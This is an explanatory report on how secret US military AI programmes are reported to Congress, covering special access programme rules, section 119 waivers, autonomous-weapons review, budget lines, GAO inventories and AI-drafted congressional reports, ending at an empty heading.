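# Secrecy in unacknowledged military AI programmes: oversight, accountability and the reliability of official records

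## What an unacknowledged military AI programme is

An unacknowledged military AI programme is a military AI project whose existence the government admits only to a small group of people cleared to know. Armed forces have run secret weapons projects for generations, and several now use AI openly to sort satellite pictures, spot targets and draft plans. Much less is public about secret military AI projects, because the people who know about them are not allowed to discuss them. Legislators still vote money for these projects, and officials still publish budgets and project lists that can omit them, so it matters how reliable those records are.

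The vocabulary is mostly American, because the United States publishes the rules by which it keeps things secret.

### Degrees of secrecy

A *classified programme* is one whose details are secret, whether or not the government admits that it exists. Sentient is a classified programme that uses AI. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, built it to sift satellite and other data and to point satellites at whatever looks important next. NRO officials have talked about Sentient publicly since 2013, but its budget and most of its workings remain classified.

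A *special access programme* (SAP) has tighter rules than its classification level alone would require. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), anyone joining a SAP needs a secret or top secret clearance, a nomination from someone already in the same SAP, and a signed non-disclosure agreement for the programme. They may also face a random polygraph test.

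The government admits that an *acknowledged* special access programme (SAP) exists but keeps its technology secret. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Glossary of Security Terms, Definitions, and Acronyms*, a handbook for US security staff, gives the B-2 bomber and the F-117 stealth aircraft as examples. The existence of an *unacknowledged* SAP, informally called a black programme, is itself secret. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, names Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a former unacknowledged SAP.

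A *waived* programme is an unacknowledged SAP for which the Secretary of Defense has restricted the normal reporting to Congress to a few named members, as Title 10 of the U.S. Code allows. Secrecy makes real examples hard to name, but a hypothetical one is software that finds a rival's submarines from a trace the rival does not know they leave. If the Secretary judged that even mentioning the software in the usual report would endanger the work, the Secretary could omit it and inform only the leaders of the committees that receive the report.

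An SAP protects a set of information, which need not correspond to a single project. Under the 2024 instruction, officials are supposed to create new compartments rarely and, where they can, to put a new capability under an SAP that already protects something similar. A target-recognition model for a secret aircraft could therefore be covered by the aircraft's SAP. Even someone with the full list of SAPs would then find no separate "AI programme" to acknowledge or count.

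### The AI part

Most current AI consists of *models*. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input (a photograph, a passage of text) into an output (a label, a reply). During *training*, the computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with many examples. *Running* the trained model, which engineers call inference, computes an output for a new input without changing the numbers.

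Training and running an AI model both take *compute*, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For a language model, engineers commonly estimate training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of text fragments in the training data. Running the model takes roughly 2 × the number of parameters in operations for each fragment it handles.

Military AI systems differ enormously in how much computing power they need. A large general model, the kind behind a chatbot, might have, in round numbers, 100 billion parameters and be trained on 10 trillion fragments of text. Training it would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip sustaining 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would need about 1,900 years, so the developer spreads the job over 10,000 chips and finishes in about ten weeks.

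A small drone model that only distinguishes tanks from trucks takes far less compute to train than the general model. If one pass over an image takes 10¹⁰ FLOP, a training step takes three times as much, and training goes through 100,000 images 100 times, the total is 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about one twenty-millionth of the general model's compute, and the same single chip finishes in under an hour. In flight, at 30 images a second, the model needs 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second, which a small onboard processor can supply.

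Training the general model takes a data centre and a lot of electricity, both of which an outsider might notice, while the drone's model can be trained on a desktop computer with a good set of pictures. A system's danger depends little on how much compute went into it. A military can also buy or download a general model that somebody else trained and adapt it with a little further training, which keeps the military's own compute small.

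### What the secrecy covers

A government can hide a programme's existence, what its system can do, or how commanders use it, and can keep any of these secret without the others. The B-2 bomber's existence is public, but many details of its technology are secret. The US government hid the existence of an entire agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, which it set up in 1960 and did not declassify until 1992.

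The Pentagon's procedures separate knowing about a capability from having permission to use it. Under the 2024 instruction, "inclusion" means telling the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, that a protected capability exists, but it gives them no authority to deploy it. "Apportionment" lets them plan with the capability, and using it requires approval from the president or the Secretary of Defense. An officer can therefore know that a system exists without knowing whether it has ever been used.

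The use of AI is easier to hide than the use of aircraft. A defence ministry may buy a general model under a public contract and keep only the task secret. The same model can summarise maintenance manuals or rank people for surveillance, and the purchase may look the same in either case. Capability is also hard to establish, because the people who run a model cannot always tell what it will do in a situation unlike its training data. The law professor Ashley Deeks argues that some of the most consequential national security decisions were already the least open to scrutiny, and that AI worsens this problem. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Double Black Box*, an announcement of a talk she gave at Harvard in November 2025, outlines the argument of her book of the same name.

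### The case for secrecy

The usual argument for keeping a weapon secret is a good one, because an adversary who learns of a capability can copy or counter it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves SAP protection for cases where the threat to the information is exceptional and normal classification is not enough, or where a statute requires it. The glossary's entry on "anti-tamper" engineering, which makes captured or exported equipment hard to exploit, reflects the same concerns about countermeasures and technology passing into the wrong hands.

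Military AI seems unusually easy to copy and to counter. A trained model is a file, so anyone who copies it has most of the finished product, whereas someone who steals an aircraft blueprint still has to build the aircraft. A recognition model relies on regularities in its training pictures, so an opponent who knows which ones can paint, cover or park vehicles differently to make them harder to recognise.

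Secrecy matters a great deal in tracking mobile missiles. States put nuclear missiles on trucks so that an enemy cannot find them all. According to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in the United States, Washington, Beijing and Moscow are all sharply raising their spending on tracking these missiles, and all three keep their plans highly secret. Their work on the problem is evidently not itself a secret. If North Korean crews knew which signs US software was designed to detect, they could stop giving them or fake them with decoys. FPRI also warns that a state that fears better tracking may respond by building more nuclear weapons. Suspicion alone could prompt this response, so secrecy may not prevent it.

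The argument applies more readily to a programme's methods and performance than to its existence. Knowing that the B-2 exists doesn't give an enemy most of what it needs to counter the aircraft. But a programme's existence can itself reveal something useful. In the invented submarine case, a rival who learned only that the programme existed would know that its boats leave some detectable trace, and would start looking for it. Keeping a programme unacknowledged makes sense when the idea behind it is secret, but is harder to justify when the idea is common knowledge, as it is with recognising vehicles from the air.

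### Correct and incomplete

Inspectors who check declarations of nuclear material use two terms that fit military records well. *Correctness* means that the declared information is true, and *completeness* means that the declaration contains everything it should.

Suppose the rules require a ministry to list every AI project it runs, and it publishes a list of 40. An auditor checks the name, cost, contractor and purpose of each and finds no errors. If the ministry also runs an unlisted forty-first project, the list is correct but incomplete, and rechecking the 40 entries would not reveal the omission.

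A programme's funding can likewise be hidden inside an accurate total. According to the Center for Development of Security Excellence, the funding of an unacknowledged SAP is often itself unacknowledged, classified, or not directly linked to the programme. For example, a budget might list $300 million for "advanced sensors", and the ministry might spend exactly that amount on work that fits the description, including $60 million on a recognition model that no public document mentions.

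A *cover story*, a false or partial official explanation, is a different fault. If a budget line reads "weather research" but the money buys a recognition model, the entry is false, and someone could discover this by examining just that entry closely enough.

To test whether a list of projects is complete, an auditor needs a total from outside the list, such as all the cash that left an account or all the electricity a site drew. She adds up what the listed projects should have used and subtracts that from the total. If something is left over, either the list is missing a project or one of the figures is wrong, and she cannot tell which from the subtraction alone.

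An unacknowledged programme can be well documented inside the government even if it is missing from the lists the public sees. The Pentagon's special access programme (SAP) office must keep a single authoritative repository of who has access to SAPs and which facilities are approved to handle them.

### Has any such programme come to light?

No military AI programme appears to have gone the whole way, from unacknowledged to officially confirmed.

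Sentient is the closest example by subject. Work on this classified programme began around 2010, and the NRO has since released partly declassified papers about it. But the agency asked outsiders for ideas in 2010, its director had described the system at a public symposium by 2013, and no public evidence shows that it was ever an unacknowledged SAP.

The other candidate comes from a June 2018 Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2018). More than half a dozen sources, including US officials, described a secret effort to use AI to anticipate nuclear missile launches and to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. Officials told Reuters that several classified programmes were under way. The few public details were in the Pentagon budget, obscured by what Reuters called nearly impenetrable jargon. The sources spoke anonymously because the research was classified, so the report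 is good evidence that the work existed but not official confirmation. It also does not establish that any of the programmes was unacknowledged, as opposed to classified and obscure. The Express Tribune's *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* is the same Reuters story, so it is not independent evidence.

Very little follows from the lack of a confirmed case, because the public record could look exactly the same whether there were no black AI programmes or dozens that had stayed secret. Modern machine learning became useful to armed forces only in the 2010s, and declassification can take far longer than the time since then. The NRO only partly declassified Jumpseat, a satellite system that monitored Soviet forces during the Cold War and served for 35 years, in January 2026, according to The War Zone's *Top Secret Spy Satellite Declassified By National Reconnaissance Office*. Files can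 also stay secret after a programme closes, because the 2024 instruction lets officials archive a finished SAP, and an archived SAP keeps its old protections.

The evidence on unacknowledged military AI programmes is mostly indirect. It comes from laws that require reporting, budgets, audits, traces of electricity and chip use, insiders' accounts, and comparisons with older secret programmes that did not involve AI.

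Those older programmes are a biased sample. Outsiders generally learn of a secret programme because someone leaked it, it went wrong, or the government chose to declassify it. The War Zone's *Special Access Programs and the Pentagon's Ecosystem of Secrecy* dates public awareness of black programmes in general to the mid-1980s and the scandal over Yellow Fruit, a secret US Army project.

If fraud and failure make black programmes more likely to become public, the known cases will make such programmes look worse run than they are. Suppose a government runs 100 black programmes, 20 of which end in fraud or failure. If half of those 20 become public, along with 5 per cent of the other 80, the public knows of 14 programmes, 10 of which ended in fraud or failure. That is a rate of 71 per cent, compared with a true rate of 20 per cent. Declassification probably has the opposite effect, because officials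 choose what to release and are more comfortable publishing an old success than a recent embarrassment. Nobody without access to the full list of programmes can say which effect is larger.

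## What the law requires to be reported, and to whom

Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1987, requires the Secretary of Defense to tell certain congressional committees about the department's special access programmes (SAPs), including unacknowledged ones. It does not mention AI, so SAPs that involve AI come under the same rules as any others.

### Section 119, step by step

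The reports go to the "defense committees", the law's term for the Senate and House Armed Services and Appropriations committees and the defence subcommittee of each Appropriations committee. Other members of Congress vote on the funding but have no right to the reports.

The Pentagon's first duty is to notify the committees of a new programme and wait 30 days before starting it. Congress added the delay in 1990. Section 119 gives the committees no veto, but if they object, they can argue with the Secretary or persuade Congress to refuse to fund the programme.

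By 1 February each year, the Secretary must report on each new SAP, justifying the extra protection, estimating the programme's total cost, and identifying existing programmes with a similar technology or mission. Identifying similar programmes could be useful for AI, because it might show that two services were paying for much the same recognition model.

A second report, due by 1 March, covers all SAPs in the budget. It gives the total request and then, for each programme:

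- a brief description and a brief discussion of the main milestones
- the actual cost in every past year
- the estimated total cost, with estimates for the current year, the budget year and the four years after it

The committees must also get 14 days' notice before the Pentagon declassifies information about a SAP or changes a programme's classification. In exceptional circumstances the notice can come later, but still before the change. If the Pentagon changes its criteria for creating SAPs, it must tell the committees promptly.

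The public texts do not settle whether section 119 still requires the February and March reports. A note in the official code records that the duty to submit them ended on 31 December 2021, under a 2016 law. The wording of the duty remains in the code, and an online copy checked in August 2026, the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, omits the note. The Pentagon probably still reports every year, because its 2024 policy directive requires its SAP office to coordinate annual reports in line with congressional requirements. The note does not affect the 30-day notice.

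### The waiver

The Secretary can leave information out of the February report, the March report or a declassification notice only after determining, case by case, that including it would harm national security. The law then requires the Secretary to give the omitted information, and the reason for omitting it, to the chair and the ranking minority member (the senior member from the other party) of each defense committee.

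The Federation of American Scientists says eight members of Congress may be told about a waived programme, two for each of the four full committees. The law's definition also lists the two defence subcommittees, and including their leaders would bring the total to 12, or fewer if one person held two posts. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017), a policy directive on special access programmes, the committees' staff directors could also have access, as could the leaders of the intelligence committees for programmes within their remit. That directive is older than the Pentagon's 2024 rules and may no longer apply.

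The waiver in section 119 covers the contents of reports and declassification notices, but not the 30-day notice. Read literally, the section means that the full committees should still be told that a waived programme is about to start. The Federation's account and the Air Force policy both suggest that in practice only the committees' leaders are told.

### One programme, two routes

Suppose the Pentagon wants to build the submarine-finding software imagined earlier and notifies Congress on 1 September 2027. For the table, also suppose that the February and March reports continue and that the Secretary uses the waiver as fully as the law allows.

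| When | Ordinary SAP | Waived SAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September 2027 | The defense committees receive notice of the programme | Probably only the committees' leaders receive notice |
| 1 October 2027 | Work can begin | Work can begin |
| By 1 February 2028 | The committees receive the justification, a cost estimate and a list of similar programmes | The leaders receive these details, plus the reason for the waiver |
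| By 1 March 2028, then yearly | The committees receive a brief description, milestones, past costs and forecasts | The leaders receive these details, plus the reason for the waiver |
| 14 days before declassification | The committees receive the plan and the reasons for it | The leaders receive any details the Secretary withholds from the committees |

The public learns nothing on either route until the Pentagon declassifies something.

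Both routes apply only if the software counts as a new SAP, which the law defines as one that no earlier notice has covered. Because officials are meant to reuse existing SAPs where they can, they might put the software inside one that already protects undersea surveillance, then argue that the committees were notified years earlier. The software's cost should still be in the March report, but possibly as part of a larger figure.

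### Secret programmes that are not SAPs

The Pentagon also restricts some classified work through *alternative compensatory control measures*, a lighter system that typically uses a code word and a list of people allowed access. Section 119a, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures*, applies nearly the same reports, waiver and 30-day wait to these programmes.

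Unlike section 119, this lighter system lets the Secretary begin at once and notify the committees within 10 days if waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage to the national security". Work on the submarine software could therefore start before anyone in Congress had heard of it.

Section 119a also contains the broadest guarantee of access, which Congress added in December 2021. It bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from doing anything that limits the defense committees' access to classified programmes, including SAPs, that they could already see, or to later ones within their jurisdiction. But the section sets no penalty for violations and does not explain how the guarantee affects the waiver, which remains in place. A committee also could not complain about losing access to a programme it did not know existed.

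Sections 119 and 119a apply only to Defense Department programmes. A separate provision, 50 U.S.C. 3348a, covers sensitive programmes at other agencies. If the CIA built the submarine software, it would not belong in the Pentagon's section 119 reports.

### The Pentagon's own rules and cover stories

The 2024 directive requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to approve any SAP that protects new kinds of information. Each SAP also has an "oversight authority", who is either one of four under secretaries or the director of the SAP office. These officials belong to the department that runs the programmes, so outside scrutiny has to come from somewhere else.

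The directive also controls what reaches Congress. Anyone cleared for a SAP who briefs a member or an aide on it must tell the SAP office, which keeps records of the SAP information Congress receives. Contractors need the director's approval before they give Congress any SAP material, so an engineer who thought the submarine software was failing could not simply take the test results to a committee. The approval rule protects real secrets, but it also gives the Pentagon a say over what evidence Congress gets from contractors.

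Neither section 119 nor the 2024 directive mentions cover stories, which fall under security rules. A draft supplement to the Pentagon's industrial security manual, written in the early 1990s, allowed contractors to use them for unacknowledged programmes. The story had to be believable and could not reveal the true nature of the contract. The draft is good evidence that officials planned for false explanations, but it does not show how often anyone used one. The Department of Defense has since rewritten its SAP security procedures more than once, most recently in the *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025).

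Section 119 lets the Secretary withhold information from most of a committee, but nothing in it permits the Secretary to give Congress a false description of a programme, even if the programme has a cover story for the public. A programme could therefore be described falsely in a contract notice and accurately in the March report, and only someone with both documents could see the mismatch.

### The review of autonomous weapons

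Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before units receive it. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

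The 2023 revision of the Defense Department's autonomous weapons policy grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles and a decision flowchart, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). It still did not forbid any type of weapon. The policy has no exemption for secrecy, so an autonomous weapon inside a special access program (SAP) should go through the same review. Cyber weapons are exempt, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted of the earlier version, so a secret program that chose which computers to attack would not need the review.

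Outsiders do not learn the results of the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process or would do so. We can therefore infer very little from the lack of publicly known reviewed weapons.

The directive's categories also depend on how a commander intends to use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can recognise and track targets by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that a human operator still decides whether to attack. Under that procedure, the drone is reportedly semi-autonomous. Changing the procedure could make it autonomous without changing the drone, and a reviewer who looked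 only at the approved procedure could miss what the weapon can do.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The submarine software only finds submarines, so it would probably not trigger the senior review as long as a sailor chose which one to attack, however much the sailor relied on the software.

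On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in late July, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

The Pentagon has not released its current targeting doctrine, although the document is unclassified. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, and the new text anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them.

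### Reports to Congress on military AI

Congress has added some reporting duties specific to AI. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires a report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The act for 2026 goes further on exceptions. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) reviewed its text shortly before Congress passed it. Under section 1061, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees when it waives Directive 3000.09 and describe each weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Toh notes that the section does not limit waivers. It also does not cover weapons outside the directive, such as AI cyber tools, because they need no waiver.

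For a secret weapon, section 1061 requires the description to go to the committees, while section 119 lets the Secretary limit sensitive details of a special access programme (SAP) to the committees' leaders. The section 119 waiver covers only reports under that section, so the committees have a reasonable claim to the full description, though the Pentagon would probably resist it.

Most of the other AI provisions assign tasks within the executive branch. Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its safety and lawfulness, and section 6603 requires testing standards for widely available models that the agencies use. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for addressing security risks, such as training data being stolen or tampered with. The act also sets up a steering committee of senior officials on artificial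 general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. These provisions can improve the government's own knowledge of secret systems, but outside overseers can't use classified evaluations they never receive.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act, finished on 10 June 2026, would require more. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the 3000.09 review into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it by reissuing a directive. Covered systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

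These records could be more useful to overseers than another annual summary, because an investigator could compare a commander's account of a strike with the system's log. But the draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Memorandum 25 and its replacement

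President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, was for a time the main set of rules for AI in US national security. Its accompanying guidance listed risks that agencies had to reduce, such as unlawful discrimination, and called for cost-benefit assessments, evaluation by an independent reviewing authority, and whistleblower channels. According to Toh, it also gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive the safeguards.

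President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, ending both the old safeguards and the waivers from them. The new memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads can grant waivers lasting up to a year. It requires them to report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but not to Congress.

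The new US national security memorandum on AI requires testing, holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and orders a new policy on national security AI that will include reporting requirements. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to rights and privacy as lip service. Given the memorandum's requirements, that may be too harsh, but much depends on the new policy and a classified annex, both due by 3 September 2026. Outsiders cannot read the annex to check whether it adds safeguards for secret systems or exempts them.

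A presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute, so the duties in section 119 and the defence acts survive the change. This is a good argument for putting reporting rules in legislation, since the safeguards in Memorandum 25 lasted less than two years.

### The British arrangement

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of section 119. No statute requires the Ministry of Defence to notify Parliament before it starts a secret programme.

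The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from the two houses, has the best access to secrets of any parliamentary body. It oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ and, by agreement with the prime minister, Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports before publication. The House of Commons Defence Committee scrutinises the ministry's policy and spending more generally, but it has no statutory right to secret material and depends on what the ministry agrees to share.

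The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask about the submarine software if Defence Intelligence ran it. If the Royal Navy ran it as part of a weapon, oversight would fall mainly to the Defence Committee, which might never learn that the software existed.

A recent case unrelated to AI shows the weakness of relying on the ministry to choose what it discloses. In July 2025 the government admitted that it had kept secret, for nearly two years and with the help of a court order, a serious leak of data about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. It had also set up a secret resettlement scheme in response. The ministry had not told the Intelligence and Security Committee.

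The American waiver is narrow, but it at least specifies which elected members must receive the information, whereas British law does not specify who must be told about secret defence work outside intelligence.

### What the committees actually know

The reporting laws are good evidence of what a few members of Congress are entitled to know, but much weaker evidence of what they actually know.

Section 119 requires years of cost figures but only a "brief description" of each programme. "Signal processing for undersea surveillance" would arguably be an honest brief description of the submarine software, and a committee that read it might not realise that the programme involved AI. The law does not require error rates, test results or a record of operational use, though a committee can demand them if it knows enough to ask.

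The March report could also be correct but incomplete, and the committees have no independent list to check it against. They would probably notice a missing programme only through an unexplained sum in the budget or a tip from an insider.

If the Pentagon opened the SAP office's records of what it has given Congress, historians could check whether the committees received a particular notice on time and what it contained. The records would not show whether a committee chair had read the notice or understood what the software could do.

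## Budgets, AI inventories and financial audits

The reports under section 119 go to a few committees. Everyone else has to work from public documents, mainly the defence budget, counts of AI projects and the Pentagon's audited accounts. These records omit some things because they are secret and others because the Pentagon has lost track of them, and the two kinds of gap are easy to confuse.

### Secret money in a public budget

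The Pentagon splits its research budget into *programme elements*, numbered lines that each fund one project or a group of related ones. A normal line has a title, an amount and a few pages of explanation.

The most obvious sign of secret spending is a line labelled "classified programs". Research budgets give this line the placeholder number 9999999999 and print a total with no explanation. The total shows roughly how much a service wants for secret research, but not how many projects the money would pay for.

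Other budget lines have a code name or a very vague title. They show the amount, but readers who guess the purpose from the name can be badly mistaken. In 1985 the Pentagon accidentally printed the name "Aurora" in a budget document beside money for secret aircraft, and enthusiasts spent years linking it to a hypersonic spy plane. Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division, later wrote that Aurora was the code name for funding the competition that produced the B-2 bomber.

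A programme's funding can also be included in a larger budget line with an innocuous title, like the hypothetical $60 million recognition model in the "advanced sensors" budget described earlier. The document then contains no sign that the line needs a closer look.

The Air Force's budget has long included "pass-through" funds, which go to other parts of the government and are largely classified. In the 2025 request, they made up about $45 billion of the roughly $263 billion for the Department of the Air Force. Counting the whole request as Air Force spending would overstate the service's own budget by about a fifth.

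### What analysts can infer from the totals

The Pentagon doesn't publish a single figure for the classified share of its budget request. The closest official numbers are two totals for intelligence spending. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress provided $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program and $29.8 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, or $106.3 billion together. That sum is a poor substitute for the classified share of defence spending, because some of the money goes to civilian agencies and a secret weapon may not count as intelligence.

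Analysts can calculate an account's classified funding by subtracting its named lines from its total, even if the document prints no amount beside the classified line. If a research account totals $20 billion and its named lines add up to $16.5 billion, the other $3.5 billion is classified. If classified funding then falls in the research account and rises in the procurement account, a secret system may be moving from development into production. Subtraction can't reveal the recognition model, though, because its $60 million is already inside a named line.

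Growth in classified budget lines is hard to interpret at the moment. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), testimony from a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, puts the 2027 defence request at $1.5 trillion, 44 per cent more than in 2026. A classified line that also grew by 44 per cent would only have kept its share of the total. A black AI programme costing $500 million a year could buy a lot of software, yet it would be only about 0.03 per cent of the request.

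AI adds a further difficulty because the budget has no separate line for it. The Pentagon asked for $874 million for AI in 2022, but that figure covered only its main AI office and some other projects. Congress wanted a complete list of AI projects.

### The inventory that left out classified work

In December 2020 Congress gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, 120 days to list every AI activity in the department. Each entry had to include the budget line, current and planned funding, and any university or company involved.

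The Center delivered a first version in April 2021. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it listed 685 budget accounts that included some AI work. It omitted all classified activities and those paid for with operations and maintenance money, such as the Center's own running costs. It also gave no total for AI spending.

The Center left those activities out because it had built its list from machine-readable budget documents, and nobody had finished converting the documents that covered them. It could not estimate how many activities it had missed, so the 685 it listed could have been nearly all of the Pentagon's AI work or well short of it.

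Even the unclassified records were unreliable. GAO surveyed 39 defence organisations and found that they did not define or track AI consistently. The Pentagon's separate reporting on information technology exempted many projects inside weapon systems because they were hard to identify in the budget. For example, a recognition model on an aircraft is part of the aircraft, so someone has to decide whether to count it as AI.

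Outsiders can't check how the Center made those decisions or reproduce the resulting number. The public report is a trimmed version of a sensitive one that GAO had issued a month earlier. The Pentagon judged the inventory's method too sensitive to release, so GAO removed it, along with the examples of what counted as AI and the plans for adding the missing activities. There may be good reasons to withhold the method, since one that lists search terms could help an adversary find projects.

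### Whether the Pentagon has fixed it

GAO recommended a high-level plan or roadmap for completing the inventory, and the Pentagon agreed. GAO has since marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented", which gives the impression that the gap no longer exists.

After a presidential order on AI in October 2023, the White House budget office asked the Pentagon for a plan to capture its AI investments. The Pentagon supplied a roadmap with tasks and dates, which GAO accepted as meeting the intent of the recommendation. In its explanation, GAO does not say that anyone has added the classified activities. The Pentagon also issued a common set of AI terms in September 2023, which should at least help with the problem of definitions.

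The public record therefore does not show that the gap has closed. A complete inventory may exist in classified form. But even a classified inventory would be unlikely to include a waived programme, because if the list went to the full defense committees, more people would learn of the programme than the waiver allows.

There is also no public list of the military's AI uses. Federal agencies generally have to submit inventories of how they use AI, but the Department of Defense is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI across the government.

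GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives the newest count, 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026, and attributes it to Pentagon officials. A use case is a situation in which someone uses AI. The older count of 685 was of budget accounts, each of which can pay for several uses or share the funding of one, so the lower figure does not show that military AI has shrunk.

### Ten projects under review

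The October 2026 report is mainly about "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo sets out six principles, or "tenets", for this effort, and a 2022 plan turns them into 64 pieces of work.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the four largest services, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included software to identify targets and to process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the US broadcaster NPR, gives the main answers:

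- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

The six teams that identified a risk are the least worrying, because they at least looked for one. It would be more useful to know what the other four teams did. The three "don't know" answers are worse, because a model can start failing when conditions no longer resemble its training data, and someone has to be monitoring it to notice. In fairness, some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

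GAO rightly cautions that the answers don't generalise to the rest of the department. The sample is also small. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

The findings about the central office are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 pieces of work were incomplete in April 2026, and that the council meant to coordinate them did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to staff the division and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

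According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, one practical consequence is that parts of the department can interpret the same guidance differently. Four of them told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have eased.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the review, a Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This is one remark from one service, relayed by a minor outlet. If the same is true more widely, the teams whose work gets the least outside scrutiny also lack some of the department's own tools for checking it.

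The review doesn't show how well unacknowledged programmes manage risk. They might do better, with generous funding and hand-picked staff, or worse, with fewer people allowed to raise a problem. But the Pentagon's internal checks on the AI it will discuss are so thinly staffed that it is hard to argue the public should simply trust its checks on secret AI.

### A renamed office

The Pentagon has also renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed staff details from the office's website. There are ordinary security reasons for removing them, since foreign intelligence services read staff pages too. But outsiders now have one less way to see who is responsible for what, or whether the seven vacancies remain.

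The new name also makes old promises harder to trace, and one must now be followed through three names and a change of supervisor. In 2021, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center promised to add classified activities to the inventory. The Pentagon closed the Center in 2022 and gave its work to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which it moved under the research and engineering chief in August 2025.

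### Reports to Congress drafted by AI

Officials have started using AI to write some of the documents that Congress relies on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs research and engineering, described loading the relevant papers into an AI tool and having it draft an annual report. He said this would take five hours, compared with 200 for staff (Fortune, 2026).

ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, who said in April 2026 that when a short-staffed team had a report due, he told them to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can." GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house collection of AI tools, had 1.5 million users in June 2026 by Michael's count.

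Fortune cites GAO figures showing that Congress required about 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. If each took 200 hours, the 1,400 would occupy around 140 people full time, so the temptation to draft them faster is easy to understand. Many of these reports probably get few readers, and a decent draft in five hours is better than a late report.

A language model can write false statements fluently, so somebody has to check its draft against the source papers. This is tedious, and a team that turned to AI because it was short of staff may skip it. The model also can't include a test failure that was left out of its source material. A human author might miss the failure too, but an engineer who spends weeks on a report has more chances to notice a missing result and ask a colleague about it.

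AI drafting would be riskier still for a report on a SAP, because so few people have access that they might all miss an error, and the committees have little else to compare the report with. A simple safeguard would be to keep the source papers, the instructions to the model and the first draft, so that an investigator could later work out whether a mistake came from the software or the officials who used it.

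### What the financial audit tests

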